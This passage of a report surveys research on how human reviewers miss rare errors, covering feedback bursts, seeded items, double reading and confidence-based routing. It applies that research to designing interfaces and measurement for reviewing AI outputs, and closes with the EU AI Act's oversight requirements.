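*When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, points out that feedback on every real item is impossible, because if somebody already knew the right answers, there would be no need for the screener. The study's data also don't support feedback as a cure for missing rare fakes.

Feedback may still help if targets are common among the items on which reviewers receive it. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed more than 300,000 judgments by 803 DiagnosUs users, who said whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Users saw the images in blocks of 80, with or without feedback, and melanomas made up 20% or 50% of each block.

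People were more willing to report melanoma in the next block after a 50% block with feedback, and less willing after a 20% block with feedback. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block, and sensitivity hardly changed with or without feedback. This supports the idea that reviewers trained on error-rich material carry a looser criterion into their work, at least for the next 80 items.

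Wolfe and his colleagues had tried a version of this in their 2007 baggage experiments. People searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 bags interrupted the search, with targets in half the bags and feedback on every answer. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that with these bursts people did not miss a larger share of targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. But false alarms rose, and sensitivity stayed about the same. The method also requires people to search 400 extra bags for every 1,000 real ones.

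*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts were the only one of seven remedies in that project to increase detection of rare targets. Chen and Howe, however, report that frequent decoys also helped when they were the same kind of object as the rare target, as when one tool appeared often and another rarely. A water bottle that appeared in 44% of displays did not improve detection of a gun that appeared in 1%. If this holds for AI output, practice at spotting broken links will not help reviewers find invented court cases.

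Two later studies, one with cytologists screening for cervical cancer and the other with the newly trained airport officers, found that bursts improved sensitivity as well as loosening the criterion. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts can raise sensitivity only in tasks where rarity has lowered it. That would make sense if rarity had led people to stop searching early, since stopping early lowers measured $d'$ and a burst might get them to search properly again.

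How long the effect of a burst lasts is unclear. Chen and Howe cite search experiments in which it wore off within a few dozen items. Wolfe found it just as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and still present in people who came back more than two hours later. The results may differ because Wolfe's participants judged one skin lesion at a time and had nothing to search for. Reading a long AI report is more like the search tasks.

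Employers could also loosen reviewers' criterion for reporting an error by giving them false feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography task in which feedback after each block exaggerated how many cancers people had missed. People became so ready to report cancer that the usual effect of rarity reversed. This takes little effort, but reviewers who discover the exaggeration have little reason to believe later feedback.

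### Seeded items mixed into the work

Unlike bursts, which interrupt the work, seeded items are part of the stream. Chen and Howe tested whether seeded items could replace the second reader in breast screening. In the Australian service they used as their model, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. With one first reader per image instead of two, each reader would have half as many images to read, which would leave time for seeded ones.

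In their more realistic experiment, students looked for faint discs with fuzzy edges, which stood for malignant tumours, and ignored discs with sharp edges. Real targets appeared in 4% of the test images. The new method added about 71 images with seeded targets for every 100 test images, which raised overall prevalence to 44%. The students knew about the seeded images and got feedback only on those. Other students reviewed the targets that these students reported in the test images.

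The seeded method probably caught more targets than double screening did (odds of about 9 to 1), but it nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%. The odds that it improved sensitivity were slightly worse than even. In an earlier experiment with letters on a noisy background, the odds were about 3 to 1 in favor of higher sensitivity, but the letters were easier to tell from the background than the discs were.

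Chen and Howe concluded that a 20% false alarm rate would be too high for a screening service and advised against a clinical trial. The break-even formula supports this conclusion for a disease found in well under 1% of women, unless a miss is enormously more harmful than a recall. The result is weaker evidence against seeded items in general, because the comparison was with two first readers. A company that has one reviewer per output and doesn't intend to hire another would want to compare one reviewer with seeded errors against one without them.

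Airports already use seeded items on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images of passengers' bags, and many countries require it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, say it is meant to improve detection and identify officers who miss too many threats. They had screeners rate the realism of a sample of projected images, because some contain visual artefacts or implausible combinations of threat and bag. Screeners could learn to spot the artefacts, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding real bombs. Realism ratings cannot show whether the system improves screeners' sensitivity, loosens their criterion for reporting a threat, or does neither.

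Well-made seeded items can pass as ordinary cases. None of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study reported recognising an inserted mammogram as out of place. But the researchers thought the inserted cases were too few to change the radiologists' behaviour. A few seeded items can therefore measure the miss rate without doing much to reduce it. Anthropic likewise used one dangerous command per session to measure how well people review an AI agent's requests, without trying to improve their reviewing.

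### Paying more for rare targets

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) tested whether a higher reward makes up for a target's rarity. People recruited online memorised three household objects and looked for them in displays of eight. Half of the displays contained one of the three. Of those, 70% had the common target, 20% the medium-frequency one and 10% the rare one. Correct answers within a second earned points, which served as tickets in a £25 lottery.

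In one experiment, the rare target was worth seven points and the common one was worth one. A 10% chance of seven points has the same expected value as a 70% chance of one point, so someone trying to maximise points had as much reason to look for the rare target as for the common one. People still missed the rare target more often and took longer to find it, but the gap was smaller than in another experiment, where every target was worth two points.

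The evidence for that improvement is modest. It comes from an unplanned comparison between separate experiments with about 35 people each. The researchers also cite earlier studies that disagree about whether reward restores detection of rare targets.

As with the Airport Scanner game, false alarms cannot be matched to particular targets, so the results do not show whether reward improved sensitivity. Reward may only have shifted attention from the common target to the rare one. An employer could want that shift even without a gain in skill, since it is sensible for a reviewer to look harder for wrong drug doses and miss some clumsy sentences.

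These participants were looking for kettles rather than AI mistakes, and the computer had a record of where every kettle was. An employer can pay for catches only when someone confirms them, and can penalise misses only on items with known answers. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching seeded errors, which avoids this problem because the employer already knows where those errors are.

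### A second reviewer

Double review has the best claim to improving sensitivity, because a second person contributes a new judgment. Two studies of breast screening compared it with single reading:

| | Single reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*: cancers caught | 87.8% | 94.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$), calculated | 2.9 | 3.3 |
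| *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*: cancers caught | 63.9% | 68.6% |
| Women recalled | 1.24% | 1.36% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$), calculated | 2.8 | 2.9 |

In both studies, double reading found one more cancer for every four extra recalls, a much better trade-off than with the seeded method. In the cost-effectiveness study, however, another 119 women out of 28,636 also had to return early for their next mammogram. The criterion for recall loosened slightly in both studies, but that alone would not explain all the additional cancers found.

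Two readers still caught far fewer cancers than they would have if their misses had been independent. In the study of reader variability, single readers missed 36.1% of cancers. Pairs with independent misses would have missed about 13% (36.1% of 36.1%), but the actual pairs missed 31.4%. Some of the cancers were found only between screenings and may not have been visible on the mammogram. If so, a third reader would have missed them too.

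The choice of second reader also matters. Two of the eight radiologists in that study specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. A second reviewer with the same training and blind spots as the first may add little.

Laboratory tests of using two searchers have had mixed results. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 baggage experiments, a pair missed no fewer targets than the better of the two searchers, because they tended to miss the same ones. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite a later experiment with mammograms in which pairs missed significantly fewer. They also describe having each person search for only one kind of target, which reduced misses of rare targets compared with having everyone search for everything. With an AI-written legal brief, one reviewer could check the citations while another checked the figures, which would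 also give them less opportunity to make the same mistakes.

Jain and colleagues had several people take a majority vote on the sentences in AI output where the fact-checker's verdicts were least certain. They compared the result with the fact-checker working alone, so it doesn't show how much the extra people added beyond one careful reviewer.

### Letting the AI choose what people see

A company can also raise prevalence without inventing errors, by having the AI decide the easy cases and send the hard ones to people. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to do this in *Too Much of the Same*, using chest X-rays in which the rare condition was a collapsed lung, present in about 3% of the training images. When the AI sent people 10% of the cases, these included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the condition was equally rare in the test images, about one in seven of the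 X-rays people received would show it, instead of one in thirty. But the AI would decide more than half of the collapsed-lung cases on its own.

The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies that an AI had passed on. The galaxies were either smooth or not, and people got no feedback. The accuracy for smooth galaxies depended on how common they were:

| Share of smooth galaxies | Smooth galaxies classified correctly |
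|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

This is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect, since people made the fewest mistakes on smooth galaxies when those were rare. The difference between 10% and 50% was not statistically significant, but the drop at 90% was. Pesenti and colleagues think people expected a more even mix and became suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the two uneven groups, the longer a person's run of identical answers, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched.

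It also resembles the shift that Levari and colleagues found with blue dots. Reviewers who drift in this direction already raise too many false alarms. Giving them bursts of frequent errors, or telling them that they miss too much, would lead them to raise even more, so an employer should measure both misses and false alarms before choosing a remedy.

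## Designing a review interface as AI errors become rarer

How rare AI errors have become depends on the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 2% to 4% wrong on a single try. Because the test uses only questions that at least one recent model had already failed, these aren't everyday error rates. The rate was higher in *EarthRecord* (2026), which asked each model 226 questions about satellite images, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on more questions than any other model, but about 11% of its answers were wrong.

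### Ten thousand outputs a week

Suppose a company has people review 10,000 AI outputs a week, at two minutes each. The AI's error rate gradually falls from 10% to 0.1%, and the reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors as they become rarer. The catch rates below are invented, but the total drop is about as large as in the 2007 baggage experiments.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors | Catch rate | Caught | Missed | Review time per catch |
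|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 | 25 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 | 4.8 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 55% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 61 hours |

The miss rate more than doubles, but the number of errors that get through falls from 200 a week to 4.5. If nothing else changes, people who rely on the outputs are much safer with the better AI. The improvement would disappear if the average missed error became 44 times as harmful, or if the company produced 44 times as many outputs. The second is possible if the company gives the AI more work as the AI improves.

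Rare errors may well be more serious, since developers tend to fix common and obvious mistakes first. Suppose five of the original 1,000 errors were wrong drug doses, and all five are among the ten that remain. At the catch rates in the table, reviewers used to miss one wrong dose a week and now miss more than two. The total number of errors they miss still falls by 98%, so a manager who tracked only that total would overlook the increase in wrong doses.

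Errors can also come in batches. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong all three times on 20 of the 226 satellite questions, so a model may repeat a mistake whenever the same case comes up. An average of 4.5 missed errors a week could mean 45 copies of one mistake in one week and none in the next nine.

False alarms become a bigger problem too. If reviewers catch 70% of errors and wrongly report 2% of correct outputs throughout, their weekly reports look like this:

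| Outputs that are wrong | Real errors reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 180 | 80% |
| 1% | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 200 | 3% |

In the last row, whoever handles the reports dismisses nearly 30 false alarms for each real error, and will probably start to skim the reports. If the reviewers were told to be more selective and cut their false alarms from 200 to seven a week, with no gain in skill, they would catch only about 27% of the errors, by the signal detection formulas. A better plan is to have a second person check each report before anyone acts on it. That takes about seven hours a week at two minutes a report, compared with 333 hours for the original review.

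### Measuring the catch rate with seeded items

A company in this position can't learn its catch rate from real errors. Even if somebody rechecked every output and found every miss, the company would have data on only ten errors a week. If the reviewers had caught seven of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Rechecking a sample of approved outputs takes less work, but the company would learn even less from it, because 500 of them would contain an average of 0.15 missed errors.

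Seeded items get around this shortage. To estimate a catch rate $q$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, the company needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,q(1-q)}{m^2}$$

seeded errors. For a catch rate around 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is $3.84\times0.7\times0.3/0.01$, or about 81. A margin of 5 points requires about 323.

Adding 81 seeded errors in one week would disturb the catch rate the company is trying to measure. With ten real errors in 10,000 outputs, the seeds would raise prevalence from 0.1% to 0.9%, and reviewers might become more alert or more willing to report errors. Spreading the seeds over eight weeks would only double prevalence, but the company would then learn its catch rate only about six times a year.

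At ten seeds a week, the company can measure its reviewers only as a group. Reviewing 10,000 outputs takes more than eight people working full time, and collecting 81 seeds for each of eight reviewers would take over a year. Comparing two layouts would also be slow, because the company would need about 350 seeds per layout for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 60%. It would do better to compare them in separate sessions with more errors, though the layout that performs better there might not do so when errors are rare.

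All of this assumes that reviewers miss seeded errors about as often as real ones. Seeds taken from mistakes that reviewers caught in the past will make the catch rate look too high, because those are the mistakes people can catch. Errors that reviewers missed and that surfaced later, through a customer's complaint or an audit, are a better source. The breast clinic study did something similar by including cancers that a radiologist had originally missed. The company can also easily seed omissions, which are hard to catch, by deleting a relevant fact from a good summary.

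The company also has to be sure that its seeded errors are actually wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI, and found that 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. If 16% of a company's seeded errors were really correct outputs, reviewers who catch 70% of real errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct outputs would seem to catch only 59% of errors. The share should be lower for routine work, but a second expert ought to check each seeded error before it is used. The software also has to hold back any seeded error that a reviewer approves, or the test itself will let errors through.

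### What to show first

The reviewer should see the evidence for an output before the AI's verdict on it. Jain and colleagues tested this on AI output and found that wrong verdicts misled people, while evidence alone did not. AI-selected highlights can also mislead people, so they should appear with the verdict, after the reviewer has seen the evidence.

It is less clear whether the verdict should appear only after the reviewer has given a first answer. The evidence for delaying it comes from Kunar's screening experiment, where the delay helped only when a box was in the wrong place. Answering twice also takes time. An extra ten seconds per output adds 28 hours a week to the company's review, so the delay may be worthwhile only where a miss would be serious.

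### Item size and order

Each review item should be large enough to include the information that would reveal an error. A reviewer who approves the sections of a summary separately may not notice that two of them contradict each other. Small items also make errors rarer per decision. If 0.1% of outputs contain one wrong passage, and each output has 20 passages, a reviewer who approves passage by passage sees an average of one error in 20,000 decisions. This advice is an inference from theory, and the company has to weigh it against the risk that reviewers stop reading long items early.

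Reviewers should see the riskiest part of an item first. Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order supports this. It used ordinary code with planted defects, so it is closer to AI review than X-ray studies are, but it didn't test review of AI output.

People who oversee AI want to sort whole items as well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with four groups of three people with experience grading in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything themselves and found this inefficient. When they designed their own interfaces, all four groups included ways to group or sort the answers. Their ideas included starting with the AI's lowest-confidence grades and picking out answers with no points,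 full points or a score just below the pass mark.

Sorting can also determine which errors reviewers look for. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and enjoyed the work more. If every reviewer preferred the second task, overly generous grades would get little scrutiny.

If a queue is sorted from the AI's least to most confident outputs, most errors come early and reviewers find fewer as they go. They may have stopped expecting errors by the time they reach the confident mistakes at the end. Mixing some high-confidence outputs into the early part of the queue could help, but this is an inference from experiments on prevalence. The workshops run by Faas and colleagues show what reviewers want, but not whether it helps them catch grading errors, because the researchers did not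 count how many were caught.

### Who sets the pace

Reviewers should usually set their own pace, and the company should limit how much work is waiting for them. The evidence comes from one airport, where screening officers caught fewer threats as a session went on, but only when the workload was high. Detection also declined during a session in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, but the cause is unclear.

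Requiring reviewers to keep an output open for a minimum time is harder to justify. Extra time helped much more in searches of stacks of medical images than in baggage searches, and reviewers can wait out a timer without reading. A short delay before an agent carries out an approved command, with an undo button, seems more promising, but this is also an inference from laboratory search tasks.

Progress bars were popular in the workshops, though one group added one and then removed it. A bar that counts approved outputs encourages reviewers to approve quickly. A bar that counts the sources a reviewer has opened might encourage checking, or it might just lead reviewers to open sources without reading them. Nobody in the workshops tested either kind of bar.

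### How reviewers give their answers

The workshop material looked much like a stack of exams, with printed student answers, points and a sample solution. One participant blamed the formatting for a return to "old habits of grading exams". To discourage this, two of the four groups left out accept and reject buttons for individual answers and included only a single button to finish the task. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them.

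Regrading can be useful because redoing the work is sometimes the only way to notice an omission, and it forces the reviewer to form an opinion before accepting the AI's. But nobody in the workshops could regrade 82 answers in 20 minutes. A company could ask reviewers to redo a small random sample from scratch and check the rest more lightly.

A company that removes the accept button can no longer tell outputs that someone checked from outputs that nobody opened, so it should at least record which outputs and sources people open.

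Separating finding from fixing also seems a good idea because reviewers who must repair every error they report have extra work to do for each report. Reporting an error also takes extra work when approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation. By the ideal-criterion formula, anything that makes reporting more burdensome should make people demand more evidence before they report. This is a prediction from theory, and both features still need testing on AI output.

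If the interface asks reviewers how likely an output is to be wrong, it records mild doubts that a yes-or-no question would miss. The evidence for this comes from the blood-cell experiment, which combined nine people's answers. With one reviewer per output, the probability is mainly useful for picking out doubtful approvals for a second look.

### Which outputs people see

When 0.1% of outputs are wrong, reviewers spend 61 hours for each error they catch, so the company has a strong reason to stop having people review everything. *SpanUQ* used uncertainty scores to locate about 60% of the wrong passages in 15% of the text. If a score worked as well on whole outputs, the company could review only the riskiest 1,500 each week, which would contain six of the ten errors. At a catch rate of 55%, reviewers would find 3.3 errors in 50 hours instead of 5.5 in 333 hours. The company has to decide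 whether catching the other 2.2 errors is worth 283 more hours of work. It could also spend some of the saved hours on a second reviewer for the risky outputs.

Reviewers should still see a random sample of the other 8,500. A sample of 500 will usually contain no errors, so it can't measure a low error rate precisely, but it can reveal a sudden change. If an update to the AI raised the error rate in that group to 1%, reviewers who catch 55% of errors would have a 94% chance of finding at least one in the sample.

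Running the AI several times and sending people only the inconsistent answers would miss many errors. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 13 of the satellite questions, which accounted for only 16 of its 76 wrong answers. The other 60 were on questions it got wrong every time, and the method would catch those only if the wrong answers differed from one another.

Using several models helps less than it might seem to. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tested models on puzzles people posted online, found that they tended to fail on the same ones. Nine models together solved 91% of the puzzles, but most of what the others added to the best model came from a previous-generation model rather than the second-best current one. An older model may therefore be a more useful second opinion than a newer one. A filter that compares models' answers also has to allow for different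 wording. Exact matching recognised only 45% to 60% of the correct puzzle answers, so comparing answers word for word would fill the review queue with correct outputs.

These results come from tests of models without human reviewers, so they show where errors are, not whether reviewers would catch them. When Jain and colleagues sent the least certain sentences to human reviewers, overall accuracy rose, but more than half of the fact-checker's mistakes were in sentences that nobody checked.

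The company also has to consider whether a person is the right checker. The questions in Humanity's First Exam were chosen because people find them easy, and 73% of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, so it makes sense to have people check outputs that depend on visual perception. But in *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people were right on 71.3% of questions such as how many objects were near another one, while GPT-6 Astra was right on 85.6%. This comparison is only a rough guide because people and models answered different sets of questions.

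If those rates held for the same 1,000 questions and the person's mistakes were independent of the model's, a reviewer who flagged every answer that differed from their own would raise about 246 false alarms and catch at most 144 errors. Replacing the model's answers with the reviewer's would make the results worse. For questions like these, a measuring tool or a second reviewer may help more than a better layout. When two people answered the questions in *FlowBench*, at least one was right on 91% of them.

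### What EU law asks of the interface

The European Union's AI Act regulates the design of some review interfaces. *Article 14*, the Act's text on human oversight (European Commission), requires systems classed as high-risk to have interface tools that let people oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum.

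These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include grading students. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

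Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or require companies to measure one. A company could provide a stop button, an override and a warning about automation bias, and its reviewers could still miss half of the rare errors. Warnings alone help only a little, judging by the experiment on road hazards and the survey of developers.

The standards could fill part of this gap by giving companies a detailed way to comply. In August, Germany's standards body, DIN, released a draft on human oversight as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has clauses on testing for automation bias, overloaded reviewers, reviewing outputs after the fact, and keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent. DIN took public comments until 7 October 2026.
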